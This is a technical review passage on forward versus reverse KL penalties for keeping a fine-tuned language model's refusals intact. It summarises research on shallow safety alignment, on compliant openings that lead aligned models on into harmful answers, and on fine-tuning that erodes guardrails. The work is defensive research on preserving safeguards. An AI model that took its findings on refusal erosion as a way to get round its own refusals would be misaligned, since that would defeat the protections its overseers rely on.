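Their results matter for anchoring mainly once the student has moved away from the reference, because forward and reverse KL are nearly equal close to it. An anchored student also settles where the penalty balances the task loss. This point does not minimize the forward KL alone, so the identity no longer fixes the student's entropy.

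Entropy also doesn't show whether a model still refuses after fine-tuning. If the first token decides between refusing and complying, refusal rates of 99% and 1% both give 0.056 nats of entropy at that position. Fine-tuning could therefore reverse the model's behaviour, with a KL of 4.5 nats, and leave the entropy unchanged. Entropy is more informative when refusal is the minority answer, because it falls from 0.199 nats to zero if a 5% refusal rate drops to zero. Averaged over a 200-token response, however, that change is only 0.001 nats per token.

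### Forward KL only where the teacher is uncertain

If reverse KL mainly costs variety at positions where the teacher has several plausible options, forward KL might be needed only there. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* tests this idea on mathematics. In an initial measurement, 18.5% of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher's tokens had an entropy of at least 1 nat, compared with 6.8% for a smaller student distilled with reverse KL. The method keeps the reverse KL at every position of the student's own text and adds a second term:

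loss at a position = reverse KL + forward KL, if the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8 nats

loss at a position = reverse KL alone, otherwise.

The software estimates the reverse KL from the sampled token and computes the forward KL over the teacher's 16 most probable tokens. The extra term applies to roughly 15% to 20% of positions.

Compared with reverse KL alone, the chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts across six mathematics tests rose by 1.4 points for a student with 0.6 billion parameters, 2.4 points for one with 1.7 billion and 5.1 points for one with 4 billion. Average accuracy rose by 1.0 to 1.8 points. The larger gain over repeated attempts is consistent with the student having kept more of the teacher's alternative solutions.

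Choosing the positions by entropy seems to help, though the evidence is weaker. On the 500 problems in MATH500, the 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 68.7% with the entropy rule, 67.6% with forward KL added at every position, and 67.3% with forward KL added at a random fifth of positions. Forward KL alone scored 67.2% and reverse KL alone 67.8%. The competition tests have only 30 problems each, so a 3.3-point gap in the share of problems solved at least once is a difference of one problem.

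If used to preserve the reference's refusals, this rule would often leave out the forward KL where it matters most. A choice between two tokens has an entropy of at most ln 2, or 0.693 nats, which is below the threshold of 0.8. So if one token begins every refusal and another begins every answer, the method never adds forward KL at that position, however evenly the reference is split between them. If the reference refuses 5% of the time, for example, the entropy is 0.199 nats and the method uses only reverse KL. It would add forward KL only if the opening words varied enough to raise the entropy above the threshold.

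The teacher's entropy is also below the threshold when it is nearly certain to refuse. The rule depends only on that entropy, so it doesn't add forward KL there even when the student has lost most of its refusals and reverse KL does little to restore them. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 nats would include the 5% refusal but still exclude the 99% one. To cover both, a designer could add forward KL at the opening positions of every response, regardless of the reference's entropy.

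## Which prompts and partial responses must the penalty cover?

A KL penalty is an average over some set of prompts and partial responses. If the student stops refusing a prompt outside that set, the penalty does not increase, whether it uses forward KL, reverse KL or any other divergence. The student may still refuse, because it uses the same weights for every prompt and the penalty restricts how those weights can change.

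For a small weight change Δ from the reference, forward and reverse KL are both about ½ ΔᵀFΔ, where the Fisher matrix F is averaged over only the covered prefixes. If Δ leaves the outputs on those prefixes unchanged, the penalty is zero, however much Δ changes the response to an uncovered request about a nerve agent. The penalty therefore protects the model's refusal of that request only if the weight changes that would erode it also change the outputs on covered prefixes.

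### Dilution across prompts

In the earlier nerve-agent example, losing the refusal added 4.5 nats of divergence on one prompt in 10,000, which raised the average by only 0.00045 nats. If a developer caps the average divergence at 0.01 nats, that increase is less than a twentieth of the cap. If harmful prompts make up 5% of the set, losing the refusal on all of them raises the average by 0.225 nats, more than 22 times the cap. The increase equals the cap when about one prompt in 450 is harmful.

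With a penalty weight instead of a cap, the penalty for losing the refusals depends on the share of harmful prompts. At β = 0.1, a 5% share raises that penalty from the 0.000045 of average reward calculated earlier to 0.0225. Adding a separately weighted penalty term for harmful prompts has the same effect, without reducing the weight on ordinary prompts.

A few per cent is a realistic share of harmful prompts in the penalty set. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) tested a baseline that mixes example refusals into the training data, using 3% with everyday instructions and summaries and 10% with more damaging data. At 3% harmful prompts, the lost refusals would raise the penalty set's KL by 0.135 nats.

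Even when harmful prompts make up 5% of the set, an average can hide a serious loss. A cap of 0.01 nats over the whole set allows 0.2 nats per harmful prompt if nothing else changes. Spread evenly, this would let refusals fall from 99% to about 78% under forward KL or 88% under reverse KL. But the loss could also be concentrated. If requests about nerve agents are 4% of the harmful prompts, the student could lose nearly every refusal in that category, keep the rest intact, and stay within the cap. A separate cap for each category would catch this.

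The penalty must also cover ordinary prompts. *LEAF-OPD* trains a model to decline questions about chosen people while answering everything else as before. In one experiment, the questions to decline were 1% of the data, and the training repeated them 45 times, which would bring their share to about 31%. Leaving out the ordinary questions reduced Qwen3-8B's general usefulness score from 0.642 to 0.017. That training taught the model a new refusal, so a penalty that only preserves existing refusals should do less damage. But with harmful prompts alone, a developer can't tell whether the student has begun refusing everything.

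### Choosing safety prompts to suit the task

Different tasks may wear away different refusals, in which case a fixed set of safety prompts spends much of its weight on refusals that were never at risk. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two to Tango*, choose the prompts during training instead. Their method, DualSelect, starts with a pool of safety prompts paired with safe responses. It gives each pair the score

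loss on the safe response − c × cosine(safety gradient, task gradient),

where c is a constant. The cosine is negative when the task's update would make the safe response less likely, so the highest scores go to responses that the student already reproduces poorly and that the task is making worse. Once per pass through the data, DualSelect picks the top 10% of the pool and adds their gradient to the task's updates. It also drops the task examples that conflict most with the chosen safety pairs.

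One experiment fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on fixed task examples and varied only the safety pairs. A judge compared each model's responses on two safety tests with those of an ordinarily fine-tuned model. The model trained with a fixed random selection of pairs won 80.8% of comparisons, compared with 84.5% for the best fixed selection and 88.0% for DualSelect. In a separate check on 1,024 unused safety prompts, the median forward KL from the aligned model after 50 training steps was 0.046 nats lower with DualSelect's selection than with task training alone, and 0.025 nats lower with a fixed selection. Using the whole pool of safety pairs did worse than using 10% of it.

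For developers who have safety prompts but no safe responses, Chen, Zhang and colleagues describe a variant that replaces the loss on each response with

KL( aligned starting model(· | prompt) ‖ student(· | prompt) ).

This is a forward KL on safety-sensitive prompts, so its gradient on each logit, q − p, is zero while the student is still an exact copy of the aligned model. The penalty still works normally, since there is no drift to correct yet, but DualSelect can't score prompts because a zero gradient has no direction to compare with the task gradient. The variant therefore needs a short warm-up on the task alone before it can choose prompts.

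A loss on safe responses and a KL penalty have different effects from the first training step. If the aligned model refuses a prompt 80% of the time, training on an example refusal raises that rate, while the KL penalizes any move away from 80%. The main experiments used safe responses, so their results don't show how well the KL variant preserves refusals.

The right target can also differ between prompts. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) takes a model that no longer refuses harmful requests and trains it towards the original aligned model on harmful prompts and towards the fine-tuned model on task prompts. Using the original model as the target for both would undo some of what the model learned in fine-tuning. *Safety Anchor* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on changes in the model's final internal state on a fixed set of high-risk prompts. This method still depends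 on which prompts the developer chooses.

### Who should write the partial responses?

A prompt alone is only the first prefix. To compute the penalty at later positions, the developer needs partial responses, and their source determines which situations the penalty covers.

The reference refuses most harmful prompts, so responses sampled from it rarely test what the student does after a compliant opening. Suppose the reference opens with compliance in 1% of responses, but goes on to refuse in 99% of those cases. After fine-tuning, the student refuses after such an opening only 1% of the time. The divergence after a compliant opening is then 4.5 nats, which adds 0.045 nats to the average over responses sampled from the reference, but 2.25 nats if the responses come from a student that opens with compliance half the time.

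Using student-written prefixes therefore concentrates the penalty on the kind of text the student now produces. But the reference may be a poor guide there, since it would seldom have written such text. Experiments in mathematics show this problem. *O²PD* (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model finish solutions begun by a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Working alone, the larger model solved 85.8% of the problems and the smaller one 73.8%. The more of the solution the smaller model had written, the less often the larger one reached the right answer. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) compared teachers' signals on student-written solutions with whether those solutions were correct. The signal conflicted with correctness 30.6% of the time for a 4-billion-parameter teacher and 50.6% of the time for a 235-billion-parameter one.

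One remedy is to first train the teacher to reach correct solutions from the student's prefixes, as *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) does. Another is to go back to prefixes close to the teacher's own. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) does this, and it raised a student's average mathematics score by 1.4 to 2.7 points, depending on the teacher. On search tasks, where the teacher handled the student's text well, student prefixes were already good enough.

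Anchoring has an advantage over these experiments because the student begins as a copy of the reference, so the mismatch appears only as the student drifts. For refusals, though, the most important drift is towards compliant openings, which an aligned reference rarely produced during its own training.

### Safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, computed the KL between aligned models and their unaligned predecessors at each token of harmful answers to 330 requests. The KL was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, so after a compliant opening, the aligned models predicted the rest of the answer much as the unaligned ones did.

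The opening matters so much because even an unaligned model tends to continue what it has begun. Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its response had to begin with a short apology and refusal. Alignment training can therefore achieve most of its effect by making such openings likely. It also rarely covers what should follow a harmful opening. People who write example responses don't start a harmful answer and then refuse, and a model trained by reinforcement learning soon stops sampling harmful openings, so the reward no longer affects what follows them.

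*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves a version of this result. If later tokens already follow naturally from the opening, the training gradient concentrates on the early positions and stays there over repeated updates. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) likewise argues that later positions receive weaker gradients and stay under-trained.

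Computing the penalty on prefixes the student generates has limited benefit if the reference itself often continues harmful responses. When the first 40 tokens of a response were already harmful, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to give a harmful answer 57.0% of the time. With that model as the reference, a penalty computed at those prefixes would train the student to do the same, in either direction of KL.

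Further training can improve the reference before it is frozen. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples that each combine a harmful answer with a refusal. In half of the training draws the refusal came immediately, and in the rest it followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary instructions with the model's own original answers to preserve its usefulness. The 57.0% fell to 4.5%, while the model's win rate on a general helpfulness test fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Because a reference trained this way gives useful guidance after a compliant opening, it makes sense to include such openings in the penalty.

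### A tighter constraint on the opening

If fine-tuning does most of its damage in the first few tokens, a constraint can be strict there and loose elsewhere. Qi, Panda and colleagues build this into the fine-tuning loss. Let r be the student's probability of a training token divided by the aligned model's. Their loss multiplies the ordinary gradient for that token by

2 / (1 + rᶜ),

where c sets the strength of the constraint at each position. At the start r = 1, so the factor is 1 and training proceeds as usual. As the student makes the token more likely than the aligned model did, the factor shrinks. They set c to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. When a token has become ten times as likely, the factor is 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at the next four and 0.89 later on.

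This isn't a KL penalty, although the same loss can be derived from KL-penalised reinforcement learning. It is weaker in one respect, since the factor never becomes negative, so the constraint slows the student's drift but doesn't reverse it.

In the original tests, after training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 4.6% of test requests with the constraint and 88.9% without it. After training on harmless dialogue summaries, the rates were 3.2% with the constraint and 23.4% without it, with almost no loss of summary quality. The harmless data contained no requests to refuse, so in this case restricting the openings of ordinary answers also helped preserve refusals. On school mathematics, accuracy was 37.4% with the constraint and 41.7% without it.

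A later test on newer models was less favourable. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 examples, 500 of them harmful. On two text-classification tasks, the constraint reduced unsafe responses on the HarmBench test from 95.0% to 45.5%. On school mathematics, it reduced them only from 94.5% to 80.0% and lowered accuracy from 81.7% to 56.0%.

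Wang and colleagues' method selects particular tokens as well as positions. It applies a forward KL to the 50 tokens, such as "I" and "cannot", that an aligned model favours most over its unaligned predecessor on harmful prompts. The experiment also tests the problem with compliant prefixes directly, because the harmful training examples contain harmful answers. At each position the frozen reference is conditioned on the answer so far, which makes it less likely to refuse. They therefore query the reference a second time with the partial answer but without the prompt, and mix the two sets of logits. On one classification task, adding this step cut unsafe responses from 51.5% to 10.5%, while accuracy fell from 89.2% to 88.7%. This keeps the student near a target built to be more cautious than the reference itself.

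*Guardrails in Logit Space* (2026), which also constrains a chosen set of safety tokens, warns that token-level constraints may not be enough on their own.

### When only one or two tokens carry the signal

A reference may provide a useful signal only at the start of a response, then continue in line with whatever the student has written. *LEAF-OPD* tests which direction of KL makes better use of this short signal. Its teacher is a frozen copy of the model with an added instruction to decline questions about certain fictional authors. The student answers without the instruction, and training matches it to the teacher at every token of the student's response.

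At first the student gives the answer. In the paper's plotted example, the teacher strongly discourages the first token, but this effect fades as the factual answer gets longer. After the experimenters fine-tuned this weak teacher on 20 invented examples, it discouraged the answer throughout the response. The table shows how much the trained students' responses still overlapped with the answers they should have withheld, on a scale from 0 to 1. Before training, the overlap was 0.985 for Llama2-7B and 0.933 for Qwen3-8B.

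| Teacher, and where the KL applies | Llama2-7B, forward | Llama2-7B, reverse | Qwen3-8B, forward | Qwen3-8B, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, every token | 0.039 | 0.736 | 0.003 | 0.554 |
| Weak, first token only | 0.449 | 0.917 | 0.288 | 0.270 |
| Strengthened, every token | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

With the weak teacher, forward KL removed nearly all of the overlap and reverse KL left most of it. With the strengthened teacher, the direction of the KL made no difference. Restricting the KL to the first token performed badly in both directions, so the later positions contributed something even where the teacher's signal was weak. The importance of the opening tokens therefore doesn't justify leaving the rest out of the penalty.

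*LEAF-OPD* explains the gap by deriving the two gradients given earlier. The forward KL gradient is q − p, while the reverse KL gradient is multiplied by q, so it shrinks when the student rarely refuses. Suppose the teacher opens with a refusal 90% of the time and the student 0.1% of the time. The forward gradient on the refusal's logit is −0.899 and the reverse gradient is −0.009, about a hundredth as large. Reverse KL then has almost no other chance to correct the student, because only one or two tokens carry a useful signal.

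Work on safety training often makes the opposite choice. *PolicyAlign* (2026) uses reverse KL on student-written responses because it aims to keep probability away from unsafe behaviour rather than cover everything the teacher might say. This is sensible while the student still refuses fairly often, because reverse KL then corrects a dominant refusal more strongly, but it is a poor fit for a student that hardly ever refuses. *EOPSA* (2026) starts from the same kind of reverse KL objective. It reports that unsafe prefixes make the teacher's guidance collapse late in the response, so it trains on selected parts of the response.

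A developer can check for this problem before training. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measures how often an added safety instruction turns a model's unsafe responses into safe ones, and uses that rate to choose the teacher's instruction. For anchoring, the developer can similarly give the frozen reference some compliant openings and count how often it goes on to refuse.

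*LEAF-OPD* studies unlearning, and its student had to learn a refusal it had never given before. Like the experiment with random codes, it is therefore better evidence about recovering a nearly lost refusal than about preventing the loss. The experimenters also knew which questions the student should decline and repeated them many times, whereas a developer preserving refusals has to guess which harmful requests users will make. Low overlap with the original answer also doesn't prove that the student refused properly, since an irrelevant or garbled response would score close to zero too.

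## Does either direction reduce forgetting in experiments?

Some experiments on forgetting compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, where the forward and reverse KL are both measured against the new task's target. Others switch the direction of a divergence between the model and a reference or teacher, and these are more directly relevant to anchoring a model to a reference.

### Supervised fine-tuning forgets more than reinforcement learning

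Chen and colleagues trained four instruction-following models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on one task at a time. The tasks were IFEval (following precise instructions), MMLU and Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target). The supervised runs used correct answers written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the reinforcement-learning runs used GRPO with β = 0.05. In the table, the gain is the rise in accuracy on the trained task, in percentage points. The drop is the average fall on five other tests, also in percentage points, so a negative drop is an improvement.

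| Model and task | Supervised gain | Supervised drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
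| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Supervised training caused more forgetting in every row and produced larger gains in only half of them. It also damaged ordinary conversation. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies to GPT-4's. The Llama model's score fell from 41.6% to 0.0% after supervised training on Countdown, but was 42.0% after reinforcement learning on the same task.

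Two of the five tests in each average, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, measure safety. Chen and colleagues don't report them separately, so a rise of 6.7 points on each of the other three could offset a fall of 10 points on both safety tests. The small drops under GRPO are encouraging, but they don't establish that training preserved refusals.

### The source of the text matters more than the penalty

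Chen and colleagues tested the differences between GRPO and supervised fine-tuning one at a time. Removing the KL penalty left the balance of gain and drop about the same for every model and task, except for the Llama models on IFEval. Replacing GRPO with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare each response with the others in its group, mostly reduced the gains, while forgetting stayed low.

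Anchoring could still be useful despite the penalty result. Most of these runs forgot very little without a penalty, so an anchor had little forgetting to prevent. The exception fits this explanation, because the Llama models forgot more on IFEval than on the other tasks even with the penalty. The penalty also covered only the new task's prompts, so it didn't directly constrain the model's responses to harmful requests.

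Changing the source of the training text had a much larger effect. The model still forgot badly after supervised training on answers that the starting model wrote once, before training, and that the researchers filtered for correctness. When the current student wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing and did at least as well on the new task as with ordinary supervised training. Supervised training on answers saved from a GRPO run also reduced forgetting.

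All these supervised runs minimise a forward KL to their training data, so forward KL can't by itself explain the forgetting. The difference between the two methods also narrows as the data become fresher. If the student writes the answers, the software keeps only the correct ones, and training immediately raises their probability, then the update points on average in the same direction as a REINFORCE update with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones.

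### A simulation with two bell curves

Chen and colleagues explain the pattern with a one-dimensional simulation. The target has an old mode centred on −3, with 75% of the probability, and a new mode centred on 3.5, with the other 25%. Forward KL trains on samples from the new mode, and reverse KL trains on samples from the student. They measure forgetting as lost overlap with the old mode, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compare the two methods once overlap with the new mode has risen by 0.9.

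If the student is a single bell curve centered on the old mode, it can learn the new mode only by leaving the old one. It loses 0.64 of its overlap with the old mode under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. As the labels "mode-covering" and "mode-seeking" suggest, forward KL stretches the curve, so slightly more of it stays over the old mode.

When the student has two bell curves, the order reverses and reverse KL forgets less than forward KL. The second curve starts at 0.5, between the modes. Reverse KL moves it to the new mode and leaves the first curve almost unchanged, while forward KL also takes probability away from the first curve and loses 0.12 of the overlap. Chen and colleagues consider the two-curve case more realistic because a language model can represent many kinds of response at once.

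The advantage of reverse KL in this simulation has limits. The forward run that forgot used a learning rate of 0.15, while the reverse run used 0.01. At 0.01, forward KL avoided severe forgetting but never learned the new mode. Reverse KL also began to forget when the new mode was 4 to 6 units from the student's spare curve instead of 3, so its advantage depends on the student already producing something close to the new behaviour. If fine-tuning teaches a skill far from anything the student does, the simulation gives no reason to expect reinforcement learning to preserve old behaviour.

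### Whether the target contains the old behaviour

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turn this simulation into theorems. In their simplest case, old and new outputs never overlap, and the student already models each kind perfectly. The only thing left to learn is the share w of its output that is old. Supervised training on new data alone then minimises

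KL(new data ‖ student) = ln( 1 / (1 − w) ).

This is 0.693 nats when half the student's output is old, and zero only when none of it is. Any probability the student gives to old outputs is taken from the new ones, so training removes the old behaviour completely, even though the student can reproduce it perfectly. The paper also proves this for overlapping bell curves of equal width.

For reinforcement learning, they assume a target in which the old behaviour has a share a. The reverse KL is

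KL(student ‖ target) = w ln(w/a) + (1 − w) ln( (1 − w)/(1 − a) ),

which is lowest at w = a, so the student keeps exactly the share that the target gives the old behaviour. With overlapping curves, the old curve may also shift, but the pull on it shrinks exponentially with the square of the distance between the old and new modes.

These two results differ in more than the direction of the KL. The forward KL has a target with no old behaviour in it, while the reverse KL has a target that already contains the right amount. Their own decomposition also covers forward KL to the mixed target:

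KL(target ‖ student) = a ln(a/w) + (1 − a) ln( (1 − a)/(1 − w) ).

This is also lowest at w = a. If reverse KL had only the new data as its target, it would be infinite for any student that kept some old behaviour. So in this model, whether the old behaviour survives depends on whether the target includes it. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show the same for replay, which mixes old examples into the new data. With a share λ of old examples, the forward KL optimum moves from w = 0 to w = λ.

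The target in reinforcement learning can give refusals very little probability. In the earlier example, where the reference refuses 99% of the time and β = 0.1, the reverse KL target refuses only 0.45% of the time. A student that converges to that target loses the refusal, as the theorem predicts. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan find a similar failure in TTT-Discover, a training method that strongly favours the highest-rewarded outputs. If its KL anchor is too weak, the model can put all its probability on the better-rewarded mode.

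Even with a good target, reverse KL can fail in practice because training uses finite batches. If old behaviour makes up 1% of the student's output, a batch of 64 samples has a 53% chance of containing none of it, and that update is based only on new behaviour. Replay also helps here, but differently. It adds old samples to the batches and weights them to keep the average gradient the same, so the reverse KL objective doesn't change.

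The theorems also cover only models without prompts, in which each mode has its own parameters. In a language model, the same weights produce a refusal to one person and a recipe for another, so training on one of these texts may change how likely the other is, even if the two are very different.

### Does distance from the starting model predict forgetting?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues argue instead that reinforcement learning forgets less because it favours solutions close to the starting model, measured by the forward KL from that model on the new task's prompts.

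Chen and colleagues checked the idea on their two smallest models, estimating the KL from 100 examples per task. They found a correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting, so KL accounts for about a quarter of the variation in forgetting. GRPO had both the smallest KL and the smallest drop in every comparison, as Shenfeld and colleagues would predict. But KL often failed to predict which of the two kinds of supervised training would cause less forgetting. On MMLU, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had a larger KL when it trained on the larger model's answers than on its own (48.4 against 39.3), yet it forgot less (28.9 points against 34.6).

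Comparisons across tasks are even less reliable. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached a KL of 34.9 when trained on Countdown with GRPO, but its other scores fell by only 0.9 points. Supervised training on its own MMLU answers produced a KL of 3.0 and a drop of 14.0 points. This is probably because KL on Countdown prompts measures only how much the model has changed on Countdown. Two methods that teach the same task may change the model's behavior on other prompts to a similar degree, which would make KL on the task useful for comparing them. But there is no fixed KL on the task below which refusals are safe, so a developer worried about refusals should measure KL on prompts the model should refuse.

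### Changing the direction of the penalty

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) address the anchoring question more directly in *The Choice of Divergence*. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL database queries on the Bird dataset. They then tested it on Bird, on a second SQL dataset called Spider, and on six sets of mathematics problems. The baseline without a penalty is DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. For the best score over several attempts, a problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds.

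| Penalty | Bird, greedy | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics, 8 to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| None | 60.0 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird, the training task, forward and reverse KL perform almost equally well. On other tasks, forward KL and Jensen–Shannon preserve much more of the model's old abilities than reverse KL does. Reverse KL does worse on mathematics than no penalty at all, and Li and colleagues conclude that it speeds up the loss of those abilities.

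That conclusion is too strong, because the runs differ in more than the divergence. The reverse KL run applies its penalty to every training prompt, on responses that the student generates. In the forward KL and Jensen–Shannon runs, the starting model first attempts each problem eight times. Prompts on which it succeeds at least six times go into a separate set, and the penalty applies only to these, using correct answers that the starting model generated. The remaining prompts have a reward and no penalty. The penalty weights also differ, at 0.2 for Jensen–Shannon and 0.01 for the other two.

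Li and colleagues also ran tests that help separate these effects. They used the α-divergence, which is reverse KL at α = 0 and forward KL at α = 1, and tried three values in between. These runs had the same prompt split, starting-model answers and weight (0.01) as the forward KL run. On Spider, the score rose from 80.1% at α = 0.2 to 82.5% and 83.6% at the next two values, and was 85.7% with forward KL. This is good evidence that the direction matters when the prompts and answers stay the same.

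On mathematics, the run with α = 0.2 scored 57.9%, 3.1 points below forward KL and 9.5 points above the reverse KL run, although its divergence is fairly close to reverse KL. About three quarters of forward KL's apparent advantage on mathematics is therefore the gap between the α = 0.2 and reverse KL runs, which also differed in their prompts and text. The direction may explain part of that gap, since an α of 0.2 is still not reverse KL, but probably not most of it.

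The number of prompts under the penalty also had a large effect. With Jensen–Shannon, applying the penalty to all the training prompts instead of only the 2,248 that the model had mastered raised the Spider score from 84.1% to 90.3%, but lowered greedy accuracy on Bird from 62.8% to 57.4%. The researchers also tried a stricter rule, which admitted only the 692 prompts that the model had solved eight times out of eight, and kept all eight answers to each prompt instead of one. This smaller set with more varied answers gave 87.2% on Spider, higher than the 2,248 prompts with one answer each.

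### A forward KL penalty and supervised training can share a loss

The forward KL penalty in Li and colleagues' experiment amounts to supervised training on the starting model's answers. Chen and colleagues used the same kind of data in one of their supervised runs and saw severe forgetting. Thinking Machines also lowered a model's instruction-following score by training it only on its own responses.

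The role of the loss explains most of the difference. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the model learned only from the saved answers, and the learning rate had to be high enough for it to improve on the task. Li and colleagues gave the loss a weight of 0.01 and trained the model mainly with a reward on its own text, so the saved answers helped it retain what it had already learned. A designer can't tell from the formula alone whether a forward KL will cause or prevent forgetting, since that depends on what else is changing the weights and how strongly.

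Li and colleagues' experiment on answer styles is the closest comparison to a minority refusal. They built a model that solved SQL problems in five distinct styles, trained it further and then sampled 32 answers per question. After training with a reverse KL penalty, most answers were in a single style, while forward KL preserved considerably more of the variety. The reward depended on whether the query was correct, so keeping all five styles would not have lowered it. A model that sometimes declines a question and sometimes answers it with a warning might lose one of those behaviors in the same way, although a reward for helpfulness would usually also push against declining.

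None of these tests measured refusals. With a reverse KL weight above 0.02, the model learned SQL less well than it did without a penalty, so the researchers chose 0.01. A stronger reverse KL penalty might have preserved more of the model's mathematical ability but produced a smaller gain on Bird.

### Experiments that favour reverse KL

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* also compares the two directions of KL to a frozen reference, and reverse KL scored higher. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics and measured the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts. With the k3 estimator, the average over six test sets was 52.4% for reverse KL and 47.8% for forward KL. The researchers suggest that forward KL keeps the model's choices more varied than is useful for mathematics.

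In their results, a detail of the estimator mattered about as much as the direction. Subtracting a rough average from the k3 penalty, which should only have reduced noise, lowered the reverse KL score to 47.9%, nearly as low as forward KL's. Forward KL scored higher than reverse KL on one test set before the subtraction, at 18.9% against 11.8%, and on two others after it. The experiment also measured only how well the model learned mathematics, and it started from a base model, which had no refusal training to lose.

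He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, report a second result in favour of reverse KL, but for a different penalty. Their method has one penalty that keeps the student near its frozen starting point and another that keeps each update near the current model, which generated the latest batch of responses. They changed the direction of only the second penalty, leaving the first as a reverse KL. Over three runs of training for helpfulness, forward KL gave a steadier reward curve than reverse KL, but it ended lower. They conclude that forward KL restricts exploration too much.

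Their estimator may have caused part of that result. They subtract a sampled forward KL from the reward, which normally keeps only one of the two parts of the gradient. For this estimator, that part has the wrong sign when the two models are close. Suppose the current model chooses a word half the time and the updated student chooses it 60% of the time. The true forward KL gradient on the word's logit is +0.10, so minimizing the KL lowers the word's probability. The sampled penalty gives a gradient of about −0.10 on average, which raises the probability further. The lower reward in this experiment is therefore weak evidence about forward KL in general, and no evidence about which direction to use when anchoring a model to an aligned reference.

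### When the teacher takes over

Work on agents gives another reason for caution about forward KL. An agent acts over several turns, for example by calling a search tool and reading the result, so one mistake can lead it into situations its teacher would never have reached. *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lets the teacher replace the student's response on some turns. The method estimates s, the average reverse KL per token on the student's proposed response. The teacher takes over with probability s/(1 + s), which is about 5% when s is 0.05 and 50% when s is 1.

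The student then has to learn from text that the teacher wrote. Earlier methods often used forward KL or plain supervised training for this, and Liu and colleagues caution that such losses may affect how well the student retains what it already knows. They keep the reverse KL and multiply each token's term by

student's probability / teacher's probability,

which makes the average over the teacher's tokens equal to the reverse KL. Their method beat earlier distillation methods on every benchmark they tried, in reasoning with tools and in long interactive tasks. Those are tests of the new skill, so they don't show that forward KL forgets more.

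The warning also applies less to anchoring than to distillation. The teacher in those distillation experiments is a different, stronger model, so a student that copies all its behavior may lose some of its own. Anchoring uses an earlier version of the student as the teacher because the goal is to preserve that version's behavior.

Their correction would also bring the main weakness of reverse KL to teacher-written text, which otherwise avoids it. If an aligned teacher refuses 99% of the time and the student refuses once in 10,000 responses, a refusal written by the teacher gets a weight of about 0.0001. That refusal contains the token the student needs to relearn, but it would have almost no effect on training, whereas forward KL would give it full weight.

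### Why the results conflict

The table lists what each comparison changed along with the direction.

| Study | The divergence runs between the student and | Other changes | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The new task's target | Source of the text, learning signal | Scores on other tasks |
| Li and colleagues, main runs | A frozen reference | Prompts, source of the text | Scores on the task and on others |
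| Li and colleagues, α-divergence runs | A frozen reference | None | Scores on the task and on others |
| *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* | A frozen reference | Noise of the estimate | Scores on the new task |
| He and colleagues | The current model | Form of the sampled penalty | Reward on the new task |

The studies that favour reverse KL as a penalty measure how much the student gains, while the one that favours forward KL also measures how much it retains. Both findings can be right, because a penalty that keeps the student closer to the reference usually lowers its reward. A lower reward under forward KL could therefore mean that the penalty is working. It could also mean that β was too high for forward KL, because the same β doesn't produce equally strong penalties in both directions.

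The source of the text also differs. Li and colleagues compute forward KL on answers from the starting model, which contain the behaviour they want to keep. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* the student writes all the text, so the estimate seldom includes behaviour that the student has stopped producing, and forward KL loses much of its advantage.

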